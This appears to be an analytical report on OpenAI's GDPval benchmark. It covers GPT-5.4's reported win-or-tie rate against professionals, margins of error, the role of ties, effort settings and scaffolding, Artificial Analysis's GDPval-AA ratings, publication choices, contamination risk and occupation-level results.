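The most common kind of loss was therefore work that an employer could have used. Still, GPT-5 lost about 61 of every 100 comparisons. If the sample was typical, the model's work was unfit for use in about 18 of those 61 losses, including about two in which it was catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that their cost estimates don't capture catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

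Adding the 23% of disputed losses to GPT-5's wins would be wrong, because the researchers asked for second opinions only on losses. Second opinions on wins would have turned some of them into losses. The new graders also apparently knew that the model had lost, since one of their options was to disagree with the original grader, and this may have made them harsher.

The study has no matching figures for the professionals, some of whose losing deliverables may also have been unfit for use. A fair estimate of the risk of using a model would compare how often models and professionals produce work that is unfit for use.

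A win or tie doesn't guarantee usable work either, because graders compare the model's deliverable with a professional's, which can itself be poor. Even good work may need correction. OpenAI quoted one grader who praised a GPT-5.2 output as looking like the work of a professional company with staff, then added that "with one we still have some minor errors to correct".

OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of GPT-5.4's losses by severity, and there is no good reason to assume that the proportions for GPT-5 still held. If they did, GPT-5.4's 17 losses in every 100 comparisons would include about five deliverables that were unfit for use, and about one comparison in 200 would end in a catastrophic failure. GPT-5.4 might lose mostly on small points of style, which would make the true figures lower. Or it might have stopped losing on small points but still fail on tasks it misunderstands, which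 would make a larger share of its losses serious.

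## How much better is GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.2?

GPT-5.4 scored 12.1 percentage points higher on GDPval than GPT-5.2 had three months earlier. Losses fell by about two-fifths, from 29.1% to 17.0%. The fall in losses matters more than the rise in the score to an employer who has to catch bad drafts.

Some of the gain may not come from a better model. Scores vary by chance, ties count as successes, and OpenAI ran the two models at different settings.

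### Could the gain be luck?

With other tasks or other graders, both scores would have come out slightly differently. The tables in OpenAI's launch announcements have no margins of error, but a rough one can be worked out by assuming that the company kept the design of its 2025 paper, with 220 tasks and nine comparisons for each. The usual formula for a 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

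Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of independent comparisons. Choosing n is hard because the nine comparisons on each task may not be independent. If they always had the same outcome, they would carry no more information than one, so n would be 220 and the margin on GPT-5.4's score would be 5.0 points. If all the comparisons were independent, n would be 1,980 and the margin would be 1.7 points.

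The truth lies in between. A task that suits the model will tend to suit it on all three attempts, but graders often disagree about the same piece of work. Statisticians express this overlap as a correlation, ρ, between 0 and 1:

effective n = 1,980 ÷ (1 + 8ρ)

A correlation of 0.3, for example, would leave about 580 effective comparisons and a margin of 3 points.

The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is wider than the margin on a single score, because both scores are uncertain. The next table shows the margins for several differences, calculated with the same method from scores in OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

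| Difference | Points | Margin if all comparisons are independent | Margin if comparisons on a task always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 over GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The gain over GPT-5.2 is larger than either margin, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The 7.8-point margin is probably too wide, because the two models presumably did the same tasks. If those tasks happened to suit language models, they raised both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect.

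GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, a difference within both margins. The improvement may still be real, but the published scores aren't enough to establish it. OpenAI could check by comparing the two models task by task.

These margins cover only random variation. They don't account for any changes between December and March in how OpenAI chose or instructed its graders, which could have raised or lowered the score.

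### How much of the gain is ties?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it published enough detail to separate wins from ties for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The last column below counts each tie as half a win.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Score with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.1% |

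From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the share of wins or ties rose by 32.1 points, with ties contributing 17.8 and clear wins 14.3. If each tie counts as half a win, the rise is 23 points. That is still a large improvement, because GPT-5 lost far more often than it won and GPT-5.2 did the reverse.

Graders called only one in thirty of GPT-5's comparisons a tie, but one in five of GPT-5.2's. The increase is odd because GPT-5 already won more than a third of its comparisons, so many of them must have been close. Better work alone would not obviously explain the increase. OpenAI may have changed the grading instructions or made ties easier to record, although OpenAI mentioned neither in its announcement.

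For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's tables list only the combined 83.0%. The size of the improvement therefore depends on an unknown split. Here are three possibilities, all consistent with the published score:

| What happened to ties | Clear wins | Ties | Score with ties as half wins | Gain over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12.1 points of gain were new ties | 49.8% | 33.2% | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Ties stayed at GPT-5.2's level | 61.9% | 21.1% | 72.5% | 12 points |
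| Ties fell to GPT-5.2 Pro's level | 68.9% | 14.1% | 76.0% | 16 points |

In the first case, GPT-5.4 would have turned some losses into ties without winning more comparisons, which would be useful to someone who only needs acceptable work. In the third, it would have beaten the professional outright in more than two-thirds of comparisons, a much stronger result. GPT-5.2 Pro's figures make the third case plausible, because that model had both more wins and fewer ties than GPT-5.2, but they don't settle the question. OpenAI could settle it by publishing GPT-5.4's win rate without ties.

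### Did GPT-5.4 simply think for longer?

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in December. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% at the slightly higher "xhigh" setting, in a research environment that OpenAI says may behave a little differently from the public product.

The best evidence on how much effort matters comes from Patwardhan and colleagues, who in 2025 ran two older models, o3 and GPT-5, at low, medium and high effort. More effort raised o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. The step from "heavy" to "xhigh" is probably smaller than the one from low to high, so a gain of a few points is a reasonable guess. Even if "xhigh" added the full 6.1 points, about half of GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2 would remain.

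GPT-5.3-Codex, the programming model that OpenAI released between the two, scored 70.9%, apparently at the same effort setting as GPT-5.4. According to the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI ran its tests at "xhigh" effort except where it specified otherwise, and for GDPval the only exception it specified was GPT-5.2. If so, effort can't explain GPT-5.4's 12.1-point lead over GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison is imperfect because a model specialised for programming may be worse at writing memos than a general model at the same setting.

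GPT-5.4 also improved on tests where neither model reasoned before answering. On OmniDocBench, which measures how accurately a model reads documents, its average error was 0.109, compared with 0.140 for GPT-5.2. On a simulated customer service test, it scored 64.3%, compared with 57.2%. These tests are very different from GDPval, but they show that the underlying model had changed.

### Better spreadsheets, slides and documents

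OpenAI said it had put "a particular focus" on GPT-5.4's ability to create and edit spreadsheets, presentations and documents. GDPval's tasks require these same products, so that focus is the most natural explanation for much of the gain.

GPT-5.4's 12-point gain on GDPval is much larger than its gains on three other tests. Compared with GPT-5.3-Codex, it gained only about one point each on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, and OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a desktop computer. It scored two points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The difference suggests that OpenAI improved something specific to office work.

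The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a similar contrast in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026). Users found GPT-5.4 much more useful, but it did no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. One explanation he considered was that OpenAI had "heavily optimized" the model for particular metrics and the most common tasks. Another was that GPT-5.4 was essentially GPT-5.3-Codex turned into a general chat model, which would make it more useful without adding much underlying capability. Either would produce a large gain on GDPval, because its tasks are common office tasks and a programming model was less likely to be good at them.

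When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, it reported that it had further trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on the test would improve, and that it had. The company didn't say how much the performance improved or what training material it used. It also hasn't said whether it trained GPT-5.4 on tasks like GDPval's. If it did, the improvement would still be real, since a model that learns to build a clear budget spreadsheet can build one for a customer too. But the score would rise faster than the model's ability at office work that GDPval doesn't cover.

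File format made a large difference in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gave these win rates for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time:

| Format of the deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint presentation | 48% |

GPT-5 beat Claude on plain text, scoring 22%, but Claude led in every other format and finished about nine points ahead overall. Patwardhan and colleagues attributed Claude's lead to its visual and aesthetic strengths. Appearance therefore already counted for a lot on this test, and GPT-5 had plenty of room to improve how its files looked.

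Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks came from different occupations and involved different kinds of work, so the format may not be what made them hard. It may also be easier to beat a professional's slides than a professional's prose. The results therefore don't establish that models are bad at writing and good at slides. OpenAI's announcement doesn't break down GPT-5.4's score by format, so it doesn't show whether the gain was concentrated in the file types OpenAI worked on.

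Spreadsheet skill alone can't explain GPT-5.4's GDPval score. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79.3% on OpenAI's internal test of banking spreadsheets, 10.9 points above GPT-5.2, but the two models scored the same on GDPval. Either the spreadsheet improvement was too narrow to affect tasks from 44 occupations, or GPT-5.3-Codex had got worse at something else.

There is also some evidence that GPT-5.4's work became more accurate as well as better presented. On a set of prompts where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. These figures may overstate the improvement. If the reported errors came from GPT-5.2 or its predecessors, the older models had already failed on these prompts, so almost any different model would look better on them.

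### The software around the model

A better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. Patwardhan and colleagues added five points to GPT-5's win rate by telling it to check its pages, letting it fetch material from the web, and having it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which a second copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The share of runs in which GPT-5 looked at images of its own pages rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. That error rate is still very high, so later models could gain a lot just by laying out slides properly.

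Tools probably contributed to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI noted in December that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so the 32-point rise between them may partly reflect the change in software. On the day it launched GPT-5.4, OpenAI released updated spreadsheet and presentation "skills" for Codex, but it didn't say whether the model used them in the GDPval test.

Adding the 6.1 points for effort to the five for prompting and scaffolding would be misleading, even though the sum would account for nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain. Both experiments used GPT-5, which made crude formatting mistakes. GPT-5.2 had probably stopped making many of them, so the same changes would have raised its score less. The two methods also overlap, because a model that thinks for longer may check its pages without being told to.

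The higher effort setting probably accounts for a few of the 12.1 points, and better office documents for much of the rest, though this is only my rough estimate. We don't know how much of the improvement in documents came from training and how much from the scaffold. OpenAI could find out by running GPT-5.2 again at "xhigh" with GPT-5.4's tools. The answer matters to companies that use the model through their own software, since they get the benefits of its training but not necessarily those of OpenAI's scaffold.

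### Why did the Pro model score lower?

GPT-5.4 Pro scored one point lower than the standard model, and GPT-5.5 Pro also scored lower than GPT-5.5, at 82.3% versus 84.9%.

Chance could easily explain the one-point gap. The 2.6-point gap for GPT-5.5 is harder to attribute to chance. It is slightly larger than the margin of error if all comparisons are independent, but much smaller than the margin if comparisons on the same task always agree.

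The scoring method may also hide the Pro models' advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro's share of clear wins was 10.2 points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its share of wins or ties was only 3.2 points higher, because many of its extra wins replaced ties. In a hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 has 62 wins, 21 ties and 17 losses in every 100 comparisons, and GPT-5.4 Pro has 70 wins, 12 ties and 18 losses. Pro would score one point lower on OpenAI's measure, which counts wins and ties together, even though graders preferred its work to the professional's more often.

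A third possibility is that the extra computation doesn't help much with ordinary office work. GPT-5.4 Pro did much better than GPT-5.4 on tests with definite answers, such as the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test (38.0% against 27.1%) and the BrowseComp test of finding obscure facts online (89.3% against 82.7%). It did worse on OpenAI's banking spreadsheets (83.6% against 87.3%). Matt Shumer, an enthusiastic early tester whom Mowshowitz quotes, had used Pro models for almost everything but wrote that Pro was now "overkill for almost every normal use-case". This is only one user's opinion, but it is consistent with the scores.

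### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

OpenAI has published GDPval scores for models released over about two years.

| Model | Company | Wins or ties | OpenAI published the score in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12.5% | September 2025 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 29.1% | September 2025 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 35.2% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38.8% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 47.6% | September 2025 |
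| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 74.1% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 83.0% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 82.0% | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 84.9% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 82.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 67.3% | April 2026 |

The first three figures almost certainly include ties. Patwardhan and colleagues call them win rates and define a win as work that the grader rated better than the professional's. But they give GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%, which is almost the same as its 38.8% rate of wins or ties and well above its 35.5% rate of clear wins.

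In 2025, OpenAI described progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as roughly linear. The score rose by about 26 points in the roughly 15 months between those releases, or a little under two points a month. At that pace, a model released in December 2025 would have scored about 46%, but GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%. Part of the difference comes from the sudden increase in ties, and new tools probably helped, so faster progress in the models doesn't explain the whole jump. GPT-5.4 then gained four points a month, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.9 points in seven weeks.

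The conference poster for the GDPval paper lists the top model's score as roughly 74%, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's. Anyone who treats it as the latest result will miss GPT-5.4's improvement.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons between OpenAI's own models. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through those companies' own apps so the models could use their best file-handling features, and reported that a competitor's model came first. In April 2026, OpenAI published scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without describing the tools or settings behind them. GPT-5.4's 15.7-point lead over Gemini is too large to be due to chance, although poor file handling could account for some of it. Its 2.7-point lead over Claude is small enough that a different scaffold or group of graders might reverse it.

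### Is the test near its ceiling?

GPT-5.5's gain may have been small because the test left little room for higher scores, because GPT-5.5 wasn't much better than GPT-5.4 at this kind of work, or because GPT-5.4's score was lucky. One small gain isn't enough to tell which, and OpenAI has not published later wins-or-ties scores that would help, even for GPT-5.6, which it tested.

A perfect score is unrealistic because it would require that no grader preferred the professional's work in any of 1,980 comparisons, and these graders often disagree. If second graders disputed 23% of GPT-5.4's losses, as they did with GPT-5, another expert might have preferred the model's work in about four of its 17 losses per 100 comparisons. The practical ceiling is therefore below 100%, but nobody has measured it. Researchers could estimate it by pairing professionals' work with versions that other experts had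 improved, then counting how often graders still preferred the originals.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with stronger models, which would avoid this ceiling. Even when two models both satisfy graders in most comparisons with a professional, the tasks still seem to reveal clear differences in quality when graders compare the models with each other. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748 Elo points and GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on the second version of Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

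The headline measure, which counts wins and ties against human professionals, is already too blunt to rank the best models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, their Pro versions and Claude Opus 4.7 all score within five points of one another, which is less than the margin of error if comparisons on the same task always agree. Counting only clear wins would leave more room for improvement, even with the same human baseline, since GPT-5.2 Pro clearly won only 60.0% of its comparisons.

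OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Saturation alone doesn't explain the omission, because OpenAI advertised two other scores there, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and said the model had saturated both.

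## Has anyone outside OpenAI checked the score?

Outsiders can't recompute the 83.0%, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's deliverables or the graders' verdicts on them. In the closest thing to an independent check, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.4 on GDPval's public tasks with its own software. Its results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-5.2 at this kind of work, but they are weaker evidence about how GPT-5.4 compares with professionals.

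### What outsiders can reproduce

| Part of the test | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Prompts and reference files for the 220 gold tasks | Yes |
| The other 1,100 tasks | No |
| OpenAI's automated grader | Yes, as an experimental service opened in 2025 |
| The expert graders | No |
| GPT-5.4's deliverables and the verdicts on them | No |

OpenAI didn't specify in the launch announcement whether GPT-5.4 did only the gold tasks or all 1,320. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers safety tests, such as tests of how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Epoch AI publishes GDPval scores, but it takes them from OpenAI's leaderboard, so they are not a second measurement.

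An outside group could run GPT-5.4 on the gold tasks and hire its own experts to compare the results with professionals' work. Copying the 2025 design would take 1,980 comparisons of about an hour each. At $40 an hour, the lowest rate OpenAI paid its experts, they would cost about $79,000. The automated grader would be cheaper, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the experts.

### How GDPval-AA works

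Artificial Analysis runs a test called GDPval-AA, in which language models judge the work to avoid the cost of human graders. It uses the 220 gold tasks but compares models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1.

Every model works in the same scaffold, an open-source program called Stirrup. For each task, the model gets the prompt and an isolated computer containing the reference files. It can run commands, search the web, read web pages and view images if it is able to process them. It has up to 250 turns, where a turn is one message and any tool calls in it. It can't ask questions, so it has to make reasonable assumptions and note them. It finishes by submitting its files, or by giving up and explaining why.

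A judge then compares two models' submissions for the same task, labelled A and B at random. Artificial Analysis draws the judge from a panel of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions. It sees documents as both text and images so that it can assess their layout. Only Gemini judges tasks that involve audio or video.

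At first, Artificial Analysis pairs each model with varied opponents. Later, it favours pairs with similar ratings, because a close contest is more informative than one with an obvious winner.

GPT-5.4 took an earlier version of this test in March 2026. Models then had only 100 turns, and Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. No OpenAI model was judging, so none could favour OpenAI's work. Gemini 3 Pro didn't obviously favour Google's models either, since it ranked the best of them 16th.

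### From verdicts to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method closely related to the Elo system. It finds the set of ratings that makes the observed wins and losses most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings of models A and B predict A's average score against B:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

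GPT-5.4 was rated 1,667 in March and GPT-5.2 was rated 1,462, a gap of 205 points. The exponent is −205 ÷ 400, or about −0.51, and 10^−0.51 is about 0.31. GPT-5.4's expected score is therefore 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%. If there were no ties, a judge would prefer its work to GPT-5.2's about three times out of four.

Version 2.1 also adjusts for the judges' reliability. Judges' mistakes push the results towards 50–50, which would otherwise make the gaps between models look too small.

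### GPT-5.4's rating at release

The day after the launch, GPT-5.4 ranked first among 279 entries on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. Some models had several entries, one for each reasoning setting. The last column below is calculated from the published ratings using the Elo formula.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Margin of error | GPT-5.4's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
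| 1 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 1,667 | −37 / +41 | – |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max effort) | 1,633 | −42 / +39 | 55% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 1,606 | −36 / +42 | 59% |
| 6 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 1,462 | −32 / +36 | 76% |
| 7 | GPT-5.3-Codex (xhigh) | 1,459 | −35 / +38 | 77% |
| 16 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1,311 | −29 / +31 | 89% |
| 17 | GPT-5 (high) | 1,307 | −27 / +29 | 89% |

GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within the margin of error, so its first place was uncertain. It beat GPT-5.2 by far more than that margin.

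Artificial Analysis's ranking of OpenAI's models closely matches OpenAI's own. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex had identical scores on OpenAI's test, and Artificial Analysis rated them three points apart, which is practically a tie. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both found GPT-5.4 well ahead of those two models.

These ratings also suggest that most of GPT-5.4's 12.1-point gain over GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's test probably came from the model itself. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a higher effort setting and may have given it better tools. But when Artificial Analysis ran both models at "xhigh" in the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 still rated much higher. Raising the effort from "medium" to "xhigh" improved GPT-5.2's rating by a modest 45 points.

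### Why the rating doesn't compare GPT-5.4 with professionals

Only the differences between Elo ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions, so Artificial Analysis has to set the scale by giving one model an arbitrary rating. In March, that model was apparently GPT-5.1 without reasoning, at exactly 1,000. The leaderboard didn't include professionals, so GPT-5.4 could have been first whether it usually beat them or usually lost to them.

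Artificial Analysis's ratings can't be converted into scores on OpenAI's test, because its judge separated strong models from weak ones much more sharply than OpenAI's experts did. As a result, OpenAI's scores for older models give widely different estimates of where professionals would fall on Artificial Analysis's scale. GPT-5 scored 37.2% against professionals, with ties counted as half wins, which would put the professionals about 90 points above it, at roughly 1,400. But o4-mini's result puts them at about 1,170, and GPT-4o's at about 750. GPT-5.4's expected score against the professionals would be 82% if they were rated 1,400 and over 99% if they were rated 750.

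In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version of the test that set human performance at a rating of 1,000. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,531, which corresponds to an expected score of about 96% against professionals. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. Counting ties as half wins, as the expected score does, could not raise that figure, so the outside test was considerably more favourable to the model than OpenAI's.

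The 96% doesn't show that OpenAI's 83% is too low. Language models used as graders may prefer machine-made documents, or miss errors that a professional in the field would catch. The 96% is also partly an extrapolation, because the later rounds mostly pair competitors with similar ratings, and a model rated 531 points above the professionals would seldom be compared directly with their work. Human grading is still the better evidence, and only OpenAI has reported human grading results for GPT-5.4.

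### Where the leaders stand now

GPT-5.4 held first place on Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* for less than two months. GPT-5.5 led by the end of April with a score of 1,777, and Claude Opus 4.8 led by 3 June with 1,890.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale again and now sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600, so current ratings can't be compared with GPT-5.4's 1,667. In late November, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856), which were too close to rank reliably. None of the top 15 entries was an OpenAI model.

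### OpenAI tests its own product

OpenAI, which sells GPT-5.4, also designed GDPval, hired the graders, chose the settings and decided which scores to publish. The education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* that, "as you would expect", GPT-5.4 ranked highest on benchmarks developed by OpenAI.

When OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025, it ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first. People often cite this in OpenAI's defense, since a company that wanted to rig the test would probably not have started that way. The ranking is good evidence that the test was fairly designed and the original study was honest. It is weaker evidence about the March 2026 score, which OpenAI published as the first result in a product announcement, with much less detail.

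Other companies' models do well on the same tasks when OpenAI isn't running the test, which is a stronger reply to the concern that OpenAI chose tasks that suited its own models. Anthropic's models took second to fifth place in March and have led the list for much of the time since. Any advantage from the choice of tasks was too small to keep OpenAI's models in first place.

An outside leaderboard reverses OpenAI's ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In April, OpenAI reported 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, below GPT-5.4's 83.0%. On a copy of the GDPval-AA leaderboard from 1 July, systems-analysis.ru lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,753 and GPT-5.4 at 1,674, which gives Claude an expected score of 61% against GPT-5.4. The two tests measure different things, and OpenAI's 2.7-point gap was small enough to be chance. Still, OpenAI's figures are not a reliable basis for choosing between the two models.

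Selective publication is a more serious concern than rigged grading. OpenAI left the wins-or-ties score out of its major launches after GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was rated about 80 points lower on GDPval-AA than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's expert graders might not have found the same decline, but readers who relied on OpenAI's launch announcements would not have known to look for one.

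### Could GPT-5.4 have trained on the tasks?

The gold tasks have been online since 25 September 2025. A model trained on them could do better on the test than on new work of the same kind, a problem known as contamination.

DeepLearning.AI gives GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, a month before the tasks came out. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 picked them up from ordinary web text, but developers can use newer or specially written material in later stages of training. OpenAI also had the tasks before anyone else, including the 1,100 it never released, so its own models could have been exposed to them regardless of the publication date.

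Training on similar tasks is more plausible than training on the test itself, because it can make a model more useful to customers, while memorising the test's tasks would not. OpenAI had already trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval.

A model can also find test material during the test. GDPval-AA lets models search the web, where the gold tasks are available, and Artificial Analysis doesn't mention blocking any sites. OpenAI described a blocklist of sites containing answers for BrowseComp, its test of web research, but mentioned none for GDPval. A model might benefit from finding somebody's finished deliverable, though not from finding the prompt alone.

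If GPT-5.4 had trained on GDPval, it should have done better there than its general ability would predict. It did relative to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but not relative to Claude Opus 4.6. DeepLearning.AI reported that GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored 57 and 57.2 on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, yet GPT-5.4 led by 356 points on GDPval-AA. (The article credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the 57, but Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA list has only the standard model.) Claude scored only 53 on the index but came within 61 points of GPT-5.4 on GDPval-AA. So Gemini may simply have been weak at producing office documents.

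GPT-6 Astra's results also count against the idea that OpenAI increasingly trains its models to do well on GDPval. The model lost about 80 points on GDPval's public tasks but gained about 80 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, whose tasks are private. Training on GDPval's public tasks would tend to produce the opposite pattern. However, GPT-6 Astra is a later model, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.4 differently.

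All of this evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI could test for contamination directly by publishing GPT-5.4's scores on the 220 public tasks and the 1,100 private ones separately. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest contamination from the web, but similar scores would not rule out that OpenAI had trained on both sets.

Artificial Analysis has moved towards private tests in general. In September, it doubled the weight of private material in its main index to 40%, saying this made the results harder for AI companies to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It later removed GDPval-AA, the index's most heavily weighted test in June, but didn't attribute the removal to contamination.

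### Errors in the public tasks

While preparing GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis found that some of the Microsoft Office files OpenAI had released contained missing or malformed data, which prevented LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, from opening them. The firm repaired the files without changing their text, slides or layout.

Such faults could put a model at a disadvantage. A professional with Microsoft Office might open a faulty file without noticing anything wrong, while a model using free software might have to do the task without that file. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on unrepaired files, the 83.0% could be slightly too low.

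Mistakes in the content of the tasks would matter more, and repairing files doesn't involve checking for them. If a prompt is ambiguous, the result depends on which interpretation the grader prefers. If the professional's deliverable contains an error, it is easier for the model to match or beat. To find such mistakes, experts would have to redo the work behind a sample of tasks and check the professionals' deliverables line by line, without comparing them with a model's.

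## What does the score say about finance, healthcare and law?

OpenAI's launch announcement has no GDPval score for GPT-5.4 in any single occupation or sector, and the public leaderboard has only overall figures, according to Epoch AI. The overall score is weak evidence about any one field. Lawyers' tasks, for example, count for one forty-fourth of it, so if GPT-5.4's score on them fell from 83% to zero, the overall figure would drop by only 1.9 points. Better evidence about the three fields comes from older GDPval results and from other tests.

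### Which occupations and tasks are included

GDPval covers six finance occupations, counting accountants, whom OpenAI placed in professional services. It covers six healthcare occupations, counting pharmacists, whom OpenAI placed in retail. Lawyers are the only legal occupation, so paralegals and judges are not covered.

GDPval includes no physicians. A likely reason is that OpenAI ranked occupations by total wages, and US wage statistics split physicians into specialties, such as paediatrics and family medicine. OpenAI also dropped the catch-all categories, which include a large group of physicians outside the listed specialties. Medical secretaries took the last healthcare place, with total wages of $38 billion. The rule that an occupation must be mostly digital probably didn't exclude physicians, because GPT-4o rated nurse practitioners' work 93% digital.

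In OpenAI's published examples, a financial analyst must prepare a "competitor landscape for last mile delivery" and a registered nurse must assess images of skin lesions, according to *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*. OpenAI gives a legal brief as a typical product of a lawyer's work. A technology lawyer who worked on the project told Patwardhan and colleagues that the legal tasks had ambiguous facts, realistic reference documents, and business goals alongside the legal questions.

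### Results by occupation in 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues published charts of the 2025 results by sector and occupation. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade. Claude Opus 4.1 led in eight of the nine sectors, including healthcare, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*.

Nair (2025), in *ChatGPT creators just revealed the 44 jobs most at risk*, an article on the entertainment site LADbible, listed a rate for every occupation. These are the rates for the three fields:

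| Field | Occupation | Rate against professionals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Personal financial advisers | 64% |
| Finance | Customer service representatives | 59% |
| Finance | Financial services sales agents | 42% |
| Finance | Financial and investment analysts | 41% |
| Finance | Financial managers | 32% |
| Finance | Accountants and auditors | 24% |
| Healthcare | Medical and health services managers | 65% |
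| Healthcare | Nurse practitioners | 56% |
| Healthcare | Medical secretaries | 42% |
| Healthcare | Supervisors of office staff | 41% |
| Healthcare | Registered nurses | 37% |
| Healthcare | Pharmacists | 26% |
| Law | Lawyers | 46% |

The article doesn't make clear which model each rate belongs to, but most are probably Claude Opus 4.1's. The 44 rates average 49%, close to Claude's overall score of 47.6%. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* also attributes several of the same numbers to Claude and describes them as wins plus ties. The rate for audio and video technicians is 30% in one article and 2% in the other, so individual rates may be wrong.

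Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that, in the 2025 results, models did well when the prompt contained all the necessary context, and less well in many occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants. The finance results don't fit this pattern well. Personal financial advisers, whose work depends heavily on trust, have the highest rate of the six finance occupations, while accountants, who do much of their work from files, have the lowest. GDPval tests only the documents that advisers produce, so a high rate doesn't mean that a model can win a client's trust.

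### Why five tasks are too few

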